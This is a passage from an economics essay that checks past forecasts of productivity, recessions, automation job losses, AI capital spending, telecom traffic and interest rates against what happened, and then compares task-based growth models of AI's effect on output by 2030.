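The 1994 estimate was reasonable for the years it covered but a poor guide to the next five years, because a technology's contribution depends on how much of it firms have bought, and that can change quickly.

After 2000 the optimists were right, but partly for the wrong reasons. Jorgenson and colleagues estimate that productivity growth rose again, to 3.09 percent a year from 2000 to 2005. But information technology accounted for only 24 percent of the increase over the 1973 to 1995 rate, compared with almost 80 percent in the late 1990s. A forecaster who expected computers to keep growth high would have scored well for those five years and wrongly concluded that computers were the main cause.

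Jorgenson and colleagues then made a forecast of their own for the next decade, with three cases:

- 2.49 percent a year in the base case, which carried forward the average conditions of 1990 to 2005
- 3.00 percent if chipmakers kept bringing out new generations every two years and other industries kept improving as they had since 1995
- 1.36 percent if the economy went back to the conditions of 1973 to 1995

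They saw little evidence that growth would return to its old, slow pace, and other forecasts at the time averaged 2.4 percent. Growth then fell towards 1.3 percent, about what their model had projected in its pessimistic case, which used inputs they considered unlikely. This too is an error of degree. They attached no probabilities to the cases, so we can't say how surprised they should have been.

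### Recessions and booms

Growth forecasts for the next year or two have a much larger track record. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, a total of 1,306 country-years. GDP fell in 153 of those country-years, which the paper counts as recessions. The table gives the results for the average forecast of private economists.

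| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms | Average error in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points too high |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points too high |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points too high |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points too high |

The count of 5 out of 153 sounds worse than it is. Recessions occur in about 12 percent of years, so a sensible forecaster will usually consider growth more likely and publish a positive number. In the Philadelphia Fed survey of early 2026, economists predicted growth at a rate of 2.2 percent for the first quarter of 2027 but put the chance that output would shrink that quarter at 24 percent. If it does shrink, the method of An and colleagues would count the forecast as a miss, even though the economists gave a fairly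 substantial warning. Judging forecasters' calibration requires the probabilities they assigned.

Forecasters' revisions are better evidence of a fault. If forecasters used all the information they had, nobody could predict their next revision from their last one. But when private economists had changed a country's forecast by one point between October and April, they changed it by another 0.35 points in the same direction, on average, by the following October. The figure for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was 0.21. Forecasters seem to accept new information gradually. In recession years the revisions were larger and this pattern disappeared, but they still came too late.

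Forecasters missed booms as well. An and colleagues defined a boom as a year in which a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its own average. Even in December of a boom year, the average forecast was about 1.5 percentage points too low. For AI forecasting, the missed booms matter more than the missed recessions, because a large productivity gain from AI would look like a boom at first. They also suggest that reluctance to announce bad news isn't the only problem.

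The paper considers other explanations but doesn't settle on one. Forecasters may lack the information they need, or they may lose more reputation from a false alarm than they gain from a correct warning. Leaving out the recessions that followed currency or debt crises hardly changed the results, so sudden crises are not the whole explanation.

The forecast errors of the IMF and private economists had a correlation above 0.9, so agreement between them added little evidence that a forecast was right. The 153 recessions aren't independent either, since 40 of them occurred in 2009.

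In most of these misses, forecasters knew that economies sometimes shrink but forecast too much growth. Others may have resulted from the models themselves. An and colleagues mention the view that standard models cannot produce large swings away from the economy's usual path. A forecaster who relied on such a model in 2008 could not have predicted the recession that followed, whatever inputs they chose.

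### Ranges for the next fifty years

Economists who forecast growth over half a century usually give ranges. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, estimated their ranges from income per head in 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. In their model, each country can drift away from a common trend, based on growth in the rich countries, and slowly return to it. For the United States, the model gives a 67 percent chance that growth in income per head will average between 0.6 and 2.7 percent a year over the next 50 years. Income per head would grow to 1.3 times its starting level at the bottom of that range and 3.8 times at the top.

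Nobody can score a 50-year forecast from 2017 yet, so the three economists tested the model on the past. They estimated it using only data up to 1977 and compared its forecasts with what each country did over the next 20, 30 and 40 years, relative to the rich countries' trend. They split each country's forecast into four equally likely ranges. If the forecasts were right, about 25 percent of the countries should have ended up in each range.

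After 20 years, 57 percent of them were in the lowest quarter of their forecast ranges, and after 40 years 46 percent still were, so the ranges had been too optimistic. With data up to 1987, the share in the lowest quarter was 30 percent after 20 years and 27 percent after 30, close to the expected 25 percent. With data up to 1997, it was 12 percent after 20 years, which is slightly too low, but the authors consider both of the later tests reasonably well calibrated. The rich countries' growth was below the median forecast in all six tests, though never outside the middle 60 percent of the range. This is weak evidence of a bias, because the six periods overlap and involve a single trend.

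The width of the ranges depends partly on judgment. One input determines how far trend growth can drift over time, and 118 years of data barely narrow it down, so the forecasters had to choose plausible values. With those values, the 67 percent range for trend growth over the next hundred years is 0.9 to 2.7 percent. Halving the assumed drift narrows the range to 1.3 to 2.6 percent, and raising it by half widens the range to 0.5 to 2.9 percent.

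Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus reached similarly wide ranges for climate policy, where emissions depend heavily on growth. In *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018), they used a survey of expert economists and a statistical analysis of long-run trends. They put median growth in world output per head at about 2 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If growth fell within one standard deviation of that median, the average person in 2100 would be between 2.3 and 16 times as rich as in 2010. They also found that emissions had more than a 35 percent chance of exceeding the most severe scenario that climate researchers were using.

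NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* gives a narrower range, with a 68 percent chance that labour productivity growth will average 1 to 2 percent a year in the long run. The narrower range may be right, since longer averages vary less than short ones. But Kishor reports that American productivity grew by 2.1 to 2.7 percent a year in the decades that followed the surveys of 1992 to 1998.

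The model missed in the 1977 test because it gave slow growth too low a probability. A model fitted only to data since 1900 also gives almost no chance to decades of explosive growth, at 10 or 20 percent a year, and widening the assumed drift by half raises the upper end of its range by only a few tenths of a percentage point. If AI did bring such growth, the model would have missed it for a different reason, which is that it contains no process that could cause it.

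### The 47 percent

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Few numbers in this field have travelled as far. By August 2019 the paper had over 4,100 citations, and other researchers had used its probabilities to estimate job losses from Finland to South Africa. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, set out how Frey and Osborne arrived at it:

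1. At a workshop in Oxford, machine learning experts looked at descriptions of 70 occupations and judged whether computers could do all the tasks in each, assuming that enough data was available. They answered yes for 37.
2. Frey and Osborne chose nine job characteristics from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. These stood for three obstacles to automation: physical dexterity, creativity and social skill.
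3. A statistical model learned how the nine characteristics were related to the experts' answers and then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of full automation.
4. They labelled a probability of 0.7 or higher "high risk" and added up all the jobs in those occupations.

The result depends heavily on the threshold for calling a job high risk. In Coelli and Borland's recalculation, a threshold of 0.5 puts 64 percent of jobs at high risk, and a threshold of 0.9 puts 31 percent. The choice of threshold also explains much of a famous disagreement. In 2018 a study for the OECD found that only 14 percent of jobs in its member countries were at high risk. But it gave another 32 percent of jobs a probability of automation between 0.5 and 0.7, so with a threshold of 0.5 its figure would have been 46 percent.

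Coelli and Borland also doubt the experts' answers. The workshop judged accountants and auditors fully automatable, although their work includes interviewing staff and advising managers. Coelli and Borland argued in 2019 that AI usually couldn't interpret financial information, but language models now do a good deal of this work. Their point about data is more convincing today. The experts assumed that the data was already there and so ignored the work of collecting it, which is an important part of many skilled jobs.

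Frey and Osborne's model also handles dexterity poorly. They expected dexterity to protect jobs, but the model gave higher probabilities of automation to occupations that need more of it. Between 2013 and 2018, jobs that needed little dexterity grew more slowly than those that needed a moderate amount. This is some evidence that their theory was better than the model they built from it, though Coelli and Borland don't consider it conclusive.

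### Testing it against employment

Coelli and Borland compared the automation probabilities with the change in employment in 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4 percent in the high-risk occupations and by 10.9 percent in the others, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The probabilities themselves predicted employment growth better than the high-risk label did. Employment in an occupation with a probability of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than in one with a probability of 0, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the probabilities explain only about 2 percent of the variation in employment growth between occupations.

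They then added an older and simpler classification, which separates routine from non-routine jobs and manual from mental ones. This shrank the effect of Frey and Osborne's probabilities to 2.7 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Routine mental jobs, mainly in offices and sales, grew by about 1 percent, while the other three groups grew by 11 to 12 percent. The probabilities did contain some information about which jobs would grow slowly, but the older classification already gave economists nearly all of it. Frey and Osborne's model also made large errors on individual jobs. For example, it put personal care aides at high risk, but their number grew from 1.14 million to more than 2 million in five years.

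Five years is a short time in which to test a claim about one or two decades. An OECD working paper by Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), covers a somewhat longer period, 2012 to 2019, in 21 countries. Employment grew by 6 percent in high-risk occupations and by 18 percent in low-risk ones. Total employment rose in every country, and rose more in those that faced a higher risk of automation in 2012.

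### What Frey and Osborne say they estimated

Frey and Osborne object that these tests compare their number with something they never forecast. Their study "wasn't even a prediction", they write in *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018). It estimated how many existing jobs computers could do in principle, over an unspecified number of years, and left out the other things that determine how many jobs really disappear. They give the example of the United States in 1900, when over 40 percent of workers were in agriculture. Someone who had called those jobs exposed to new machinery would have been right, since the share is now below 2 percent, but the country didn't run out of work.

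This is a fair defence of the original paper, which contains the same disclaimer, but the paper is inconsistent. Coelli and Borland quote one passage from the published version in which high-probability occupations "are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", and another in which the probabilities serve as a rough timeline. These passages gave readers some reason to take the 47 percent as a forecast of job losses.

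The OECD result partly supports Frey and Osborne. Employment grew three times as fast in low-risk occupations as in high-risk ones, so a measure of exposure can help show which jobs will grow more slowly. Georgieff and Milanez took their risk scores from the 2018 OECD study, which started from the answers of Frey and Osborne's own experts. But the make-up of the workforce changed only modestly. If the two groups had been the same size in 2012, the high-risk group would have gone from 50 to 47 percent of their combined employment by 2019. The working paper also doesn't show that exposure scores predict better than the old division into routine and non-routine work, a comparison on which they fell short in the American test.

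Osborne and Frey also defend their model by pointing out that it can correctly predict the experts' answers for occupations it hasn't seen. That shows it reproduces the experts' opinions well, but not that the opinions were correct. In one case, the experts thought waiters were safe from automation but the model predicted otherwise, and Osborne and Frey say the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, proved the model right. Eatsa showed that a restaurant can run without waiters, but few others copied it, and the chain closed its last restaurants in 2019.

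The 47 percent figure can't be scored as an estimate of exposure because it has no date. Many people read it as a forecast of job losses, but the method is wrong for that purpose because it leaves out growing demand, new tasks and the cost of machines compared with wages. Lowering every probability would have reduced the predicted losses, but no choice of probabilities would have predicted that the number of care aides would nearly double.

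### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technique behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists now. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Radiologists examine X-rays and other scans, and AI was getting better at recognising images very quickly.

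By 2025 American regulators had approved more than 700 AI products for radiology, according to Deena Mousa in Works in Progress magazine. Yet US hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year, 4 percent more than the year before, and many struggled to fill vacancies for qualified staff. Average pay had reached $520,000, up 48 percent since 2015, though most of that was inflation. At the Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, the number of radiologists had grown by 55 percent since Hinton's remark, The New York Times reported in May 2025. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

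That answer fits the part of his forecast about capability. Within a few years, AI did learn to match specialists on some kinds of scan, but many of the approved products look for a single condition and do less well in hospitals that didn't supply their training data. If the forecast was that AI would read scans better than people by 2021, it overestimated how much AI would improve by then, and later progress may well make that error look smaller.

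The advice to stop training radiologists also assumed that hospitals would need fewer of them once AI could read scans. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only about a third of their time interpreting images, and the rest on things like talking to patients and other doctors. Cheaper and faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans, as happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Hinton's argument included neither effect, so it would have missed the profession's growth even if he had set his date five or ten years later. If the number of radiologists eventually falls, his forecast will look better, but a hospital that followed his advice in 2016 would have been short of new specialists from about 2021, when that year's trainees finished.

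## What financial markets and investment analysts predicted

Investment analysts publish forecasts that come due within a year or two, so anyone can already check some of their forecasts about AI. Many of these concern capital expenditure (capex) by the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers. Capex is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. At the start of 2024, analysts' average forecast implied that hyperscalers' capex would grow by about 20 percent that year. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that it grew by more than 50 percent. A year later, analysts again expected growth of about 20 percent, and it again exceeded 50 percent. Over the two years, the forecast growth rates would have multiplied spending by about 1.44, but actual growth multiplied it by more than 2.25.

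Analysts count different companies as hyperscalers, so their capex totals differ. Otto (2026), in *Microsoft and Meta earnings previews*, puts the 2025 total at $379 billion, while Goldman's growth figures imply about $410 billion. The table therefore uses only Goldman's series, which covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Some of the 2026 figures come from Chinese financial press reports on Goldman's research (Long Yue, Wallstreetcn, 2026; East Money, 2026).

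| Date of consensus | Capex in 2026 | Rise over 2025 | Capex in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $465 billion | 13% | |
| December 2025 | $527 billion | 29% | |
| June 2026 | about $755 billion | 84% | $920 billion |
| August 2026 | $794 billion | 94% | |
| September 2026 | | | $1.1 trillion |

Zhao Ying of Wallstreetcn (2026) writes that analysts' forecast for the five companies' total spending in 2026 and 2027 rose from $1.14 trillion in January 2026 to $1.89 trillion by September. If the January forecast for 2026 alone was still near $527 billion, the forecast for 2027 was about $610 billion and rose by 80 percent in eight months.

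These are errors of degree, and they resemble those of the formula that kept pulling growth back towards an old average. In late 2025 capex was growing by 75 percent a year, and analysts expected that to slow to 25 percent by the end of 2026. The yearly totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which are close to Goldman's, allow a rough check of whether assuming the previous year's growth rate would have worked better. Capex fell by 3 percent in 2023, then rose by 56 percent in 2024 and 73 percent in 2025. That rule would have done worse than the analysts in 2024, when the boom began, and much better in 2025. But this is one boom in five companies that compete with one another, so it amounts to little more than a single test.

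In the consensus forecast on Vanguard's chart, spending rises by about 40 percent in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. So analysts still expect the growth to stop abruptly, but later than they did before.

Capex by these five companies is also an imperfect measure of AI investment because some of it is spent abroad or on things other than AI, and other companies invest in AI too. After adjusting for this, Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates AI investment in 2026 at about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion, or 1.8 percent of GDP, in the United States. Using the usual capex figure of $794 billion in a forecast of American growth would therefore overstate US AI investment by about $200 billion.

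### What the companies earn

Early forecasts of AI companies' revenue were also too low in the best-known cases, though by very different amounts. In September 2024 The New York Times reported that OpenAI expected revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025. OpenAI took in about $13 billion that year, according to CNBC. In early 2025 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was aiming for revenue of $2.2 billion that year and $12 billion in 2027. According to Fortune, Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 shows revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the company had aimed for in all of 2027.

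Otto reports that analysts raised their forecast for Microsoft's AI cloud services in the 2026 financial year from $18.8 billion to $23.4 billion, an increase of 24 percent. All three companies are leaders of the boom, so a fair test would also include AI companies that planned for fast growth and failed.

Revenue is not profit, either. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter in which it took in $17 billion.

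### Whether the spending pays

A forecast of capex estimates what companies will build, not whether they will earn the money back. Goldman has made a separate calculation of the revenue they would need, which Zhao describes. It covers the five hyperscalers and SpaceX, which Goldman expects to invest $1.73 trillion in AI computing in 2026 and 2027. About $1.21 trillion of this pays for chips, servers and networks, which Goldman assumes will last five years, and $518 billion for land and buildings, which it writes off over fifteen. The yearly bill from 2028 to 2030 is then roughly:

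- wear and obsolescence: 1,210 / 5 + 518 / 15 = $276 billion
- running costs: about $35 billion
- profit before tax, for a 15 percent return after tax: $164 billion

The companies would therefore need about $475 billion of revenue a year from these investments, and about $310 billion to break even. If the chips lasted only three years, the first item would rise to $438 billion, and the companies would need about $635 billion of revenue a year to make the same profit.

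Zhao notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had $1.69 trillion of unfilled cloud orders in mid-2026, more than the revenue Goldman's calculation requires over the three years. But a good part of these orders comes from a few AI labs, whose ability to pay depends on continued funding from investors. If investors lost confidence in AI, the orders would become less certain just when the cloud companies needed them.

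A higher forecast for capital spending can be bad news for investors. In the baseline forecast of *Tracking Trillions*, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) put AI investment at $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031. They consider the useful life of chips the biggest influence on that total. If companies have to replace their chips sooner, they will spend more and earn a lower return on each chip.

### When internet traffic doubled every 100 days

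The telecom boom of the late 1990s shows how far returns can fall short of spending. In April 1998 a paper from the US Department of Commerce cited an estimate by UUNET, a large internet carrier, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow about 12.5-fold each year. In 2000 the head of Level 3, a company that built fibre-optic networks, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre therefore couldn't meet demand.

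The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T, writes in *Internet growth* that traffic was doubling about once a year. He used simple arithmetic to test the claim that it was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic would grow by a factor of 16 a year, or nearly 17 million in the six years from the end of 1994. American backbone networks carried about 15 terabytes a month at the start of that period. If their traffic had grown that fast, each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most people then had modems that could handle 28,000 bits per second.

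The claim had some basis. Traffic did double every three or four months for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but people went on quoting the rate for years after it had ended. They also applied it to traffic on the whole internet, although UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, as Odlyzko explained in a 2010 message to other network engineers.

Adding capacity didn't produce a matching increase in traffic either. When the Swiss academic network tripled its congested link to the United States in December 1998, traffic grew faster for only a short time. Over almost five years, the link's capacity grew by 165 percent a year and its traffic by 88 percent.

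TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) cites Odlyzko's estimate, published in The Economist, that companies wasted $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere. Some of the empty pipes they laid did prove useful. Odlyzko told the NANOG mailing list in 2023 that, as far as he knew, companies ran some of the newer fibre through these pipes, but much of the fibre from around 2000 was never used because better fibre came on the market.

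Forecasters of the internet described the process correctly but were wrong about yearly growth by a factor of about six. A prediction that telecom companies would spend enormous sums would have been correct, yet those companies' investors still lost money. Analysts' forecasts of AI capital spending have been too low so far, but that isn't evidence that the companies will earn enough from it. In December 2025 Goldman calculated that hyperscalers would match the peak of the telecom boom, relative to the size of the economy, if they spent $700 billion in 2026. By June 2026 the consensus forecast was above that. The comparison doesn't imply a crash, because AI companies have real revenue that is growing extremely fast. But chips typically last only four to six years, so a company that buys too many can't wait as long for demand to catch up as a telecom company with unused cable can.

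### Interest rates as forecasts

Prices in financial markets also reflect forecasts, since people pay for an asset according to what they expect to receive from it. Investors have a reason to be careful because they lose money if they are wrong. But inferring the forecast from the price requires a theory of why people buy the asset.

For transformative AI, the best-developed theory uses real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that these rates would be high if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. A person who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many people think this way, savings become scarce and lenders can charge more. People who expect humanity to die out have little reason to save either,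 so the prospect of a catastrophe raises rates as well. In the simplest version:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and θ measures how strongly they want to spread their consumption evenly over time. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. A 5 percent yearly risk of extinction would raise ρ, and therefore the interest rate, by about five percentage points.

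Even a modest chance of explosive growth should noticeably raise real interest rates. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that consumption will grow by 30 percent next year and a 90 percent chance that it will grow by 2 percent. On the same assumptions, the one-year real rate is 5.3 percent, compared with 3.0 percent if they are sure of 2 percent growth.

Actual rates were much lower. When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, the American 30-year real rate had averaged 0.7 percent over the previous year. In 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year bond at a real rate of −2.4 percent. The researchers concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong, in which case anyone who bet on rising rates could make a lot of money.

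They also compared real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following 10 to 20 years, and found that higher rates tended to come before faster growth. They acknowledge that the periods overlap, so the data contain far fewer independent cases than appear in the charts. None of those countries has come near 30 percent growth, so for transformative AI the argument depends on the theory.

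### Why rates might stay low

Critics accept that people adjust their saving to the future they expect, but doubt that AI would make people feel richer in the way the formula assumes. The formula also leaves out risk. If AI might make people either much richer or much poorer, they will save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. Chow and colleagues include this effect in a longer version of the formula, which subtracts ½θ² times the variance of growth.

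Inequality could have a larger effect. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero (Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026)). In models of this kind, the gains go to people who own shares and other risky assets. People who hold safe bonds may earn less from their work, so they save more and accept a lower return. Chow and colleagues had already considered unequal gains. They argued that rich investors' wish to spend early should dominate because these investors have more weight in the market, and that growth of 30 percent a year could hardly happen without benefiting almost everyone. The second argument is weaker against Maresca's model, in which growth is 11 percent.

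Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes another objection, that "economic growth" covers different kinds of growth. The kind does matter for the formula. If AI mainly makes existing goods plentiful, an extra dollar will be worth less to people later, so they will want to spend more now. If it mainly creates new goods, such as a treatment that adds ten healthy years, people may want to save for them. Chow and colleagues treat new goods as a possible exception to their argument.

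Low real rates are therefore fairly good evidence that investors don't confidently expect a boom that will soon make nearly everyone richer, but weak evidence about whether they expect a boom with very unequal gains. Low rates are easier to interpret in the case of extinction, since none of these objections explains why people who expected it would keep saving.

### Bond yields when new models come out

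Many things affect interest rates, so AI's effect is easier to detect by looking at how rates change when news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied the yields on American government bonds, the interest rates that buyers earn at the current price. The latest version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. For comparison, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

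Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall came in the two or three weeks before a release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models. Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how predictions of general AI's arrival date changed afterwards on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which the expected date moved closer, and showed no significant change around the other 13.

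By the simple formula, good news about AI should have raised yields, but in both versions of the paper they fell. The first version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, interpreted the fall as a sign that investors expected less growth or saw less risk of catastrophe. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question "No". The July 2026 version of the paper concludes that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because the bond market moved when models came out.

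The original interpretation requires changes in investors' beliefs so large that they are hard to believe. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or 1.47 points over 30 releases. Investors who started out expecting 2 percent growth would have ended up expecting about half a percent. If the releases changed only the perceived risk of an extreme outcome, investors would have to have first estimated that risk at 2.9 percent a year or more, then lowered their estimate to almost zero.

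Other economists have proposed explanations in which AI is good news and yields still fall. Maresca's model is one. Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI makes rich people richer and that they save much of the gain. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The cost of insuring against an American default barely changed around the releases, which counts somewhat against that idea.

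The result may also be fragile. Sixteen of the 30 release dates are in 2025, so the periods around them overlap heavily. When Andrews and Farboodi used six weeks on each side of a release instead of three, and corrected for having tested many bonds, the overall fall in yields was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). Leaving out certain pairs of releases also makes the stronger result for good news statistically insignificant. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extends the test to models that anyone can download. Yields rose around those releases, so averaging all AI news could hide opposite reactions.

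### The 2026 fall in AI shares

The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November 2026, to about 12 percent below its October record. According to 24/7 Wall St., an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters wrote that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI, what they would earn from it, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

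A standard formula for the value of a share shows how little has to change for such a fall:

price = next year's dividend / (required return − growth of dividends)

Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $3 per share next year, investors require a return of 7 percent, and they expect dividends to grow by 4 percent a year. The share is worth 3 / (0.07 − 0.04), or $100. Its value falls to $75 if investors come to expect growth of only 3 percent. It also falls to $75 if they still expect 4 percent growth but require a return of 8 percent, because interest rates have risen or they see more risk. The price alone can't show whether expected growth fell or the required return rose.

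In 2025 the average share in Goldman's group of AI infrastructure companies returned 44 percent by mid-December, while analysts raised their forecasts of these companies' earnings by 9 percent. So most of the gain came from investors paying more for each dollar of expected profit. By April 2026 Microsoft's shares had fallen 21 percent since its previous results, although analysts had raised their forecasts of its AI revenue.

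The growth rate in the formula is also that of dividends, not GDP. If competition forces AI companies to cut their prices, their customers gain much of what shareholders lose, and the economy may benefit just as much. Chow and colleagues point out that faster economic growth could even lower share prices, because it would raise the interest rate investors use to value future profits. Shares of the chipmaker Nvidia showed little systematic reaction around the model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied.

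After the internet boom, the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. American productivity growth rose again after 2000, so it would have been wrong to read the crash as a forecast of weak productivity.

A fall in share prices is more informative about the next year or two. Companies find it harder to raise money, so some will build less. This matters especially because economists see a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession. The forecast of $1.1 trillion for 2027 was made in September, before the fall. If analysts cut it in the coming months, the cut will show that they expect less building, but not how much the data centres already running will add to output in the 2030s.

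## How growth models turn assumptions about AI into numbers for 2030

Companies can build many data centres without making the rest of the economy much more productive. To estimate what AI will add to output, economists usually divide work into tasks. For example, an accountant checks invoices and advises managers, and AI can make the checking much cheaper without changing the advice.

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how to get from cheaper tasks to a more productive economy. Suppose a task accounts for 2 percent of all spending on production, and its cost falls by 30 percent. The economy can then make the same output with 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6 percent, fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.6 percent. A forecaster could add up such savings over thousands of tasks, but it is simpler to multiply four averages:

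TFP gain ≈ share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those for which firms use it × cost saving × labour's share of costs

The formula includes the last factor because AI reduces only the wage cost of a task. The formula is accurate only for small changes. If a task becomes almost free, firms may spend so little on it that a further fall in its cost saves them hardly anything.

### Why two forecasts differ tenfold

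Acemoglu used this formula in 2024, and so did Aghion and Bunel. In Acemoglu's forecast, exposed tasks account for $20 of every $100 of output, and within ten years firms find it profitable to use AI for $4.60 of that $20. Wages make up $2.46 of the $4.60, and AI cuts them by 27 percent, which saves 66 cents. In Aghion and Bunel's forecast, exposed tasks account for $60 of every $100, and firms use AI for $30 of that $60. Wages make up $17.10 of the $30, and AI cuts them by 40 percent, which saves $6.84.

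The table uses the inputs that the MIT Stone Center compares.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Exposed tasks for which firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% |

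The last column uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.10 for exposure and 2.33 for the final result, so exposure accounts for 1.10 / 2.33, or 47 percent, of the gap.

Four-fifths of the disagreement is therefore about how much work AI can do and how much of that work firms will use it for. Trials that measure how much time AI saves on a given task are the easiest studies to run, but they would resolve fairly little of this disagreement. If Aghion and Bunel accepted Acemoglu's cost saving of 27 percent, they would still forecast a gain of 4.6 percent, seven times his forecast.

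Goldman Sachs published its forecast of 1.5 points a year in March 2023, less than two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The bank's economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on O*NET's seven-point scale of difficulty, and concluded that it could automate about a quarter of American work. They also expected most displaced workers to find new jobs and add to output there. AI Frontiers contrasts Goldman's forecast with the OECD's lower one, which gives more weight to obstacles such as licensing and legal liability. Goldman's figure is more than twice Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year, but the real gap is smaller because Goldman forecast labour productivity and they forecast TFP.

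### Anthropic's model for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use the same formula in their model for Anthropic and add the investment and job changes that follow. Their paper gives the 2030 cost saving as a logarithm (0.30, 0.45 or 0.80), and the table shows it as a percentage. TFP and GDP gains are relative to an economy without AI.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
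| Tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 26 to 36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP gain | | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP gain | | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last 12 months | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

For the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032. The full model gives slightly less, because it accounts for how spending shifts as costs fall.

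The modest scenario has nearly the same inputs and result as Acemoglu's forecast, but reaches that result in six years instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of the economy's work, the same share as in Aghion and Bunel's forecast, but it saves more on each task and does so by 2030. So the scenarios differ in when AI takes over the work as well as in how much it takes over.

Only the mid-2026 column draws on measurements of AI use. The 14 percent is the share of working time that goes to tasks for which people make significant use of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, with cases in which Claude only assists counted as half. The share is 22 percent in office and professional jobs and 1 percent elsewhere. Korinek and colleagues chose the 10 percent by judgement. In a Census Bureau survey, 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, but they chose a lower number because these firms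 use it for few tasks and only some of the time. They took the cost savings from trials and leading firms. The 2030 figures in the first three rows are assumptions.

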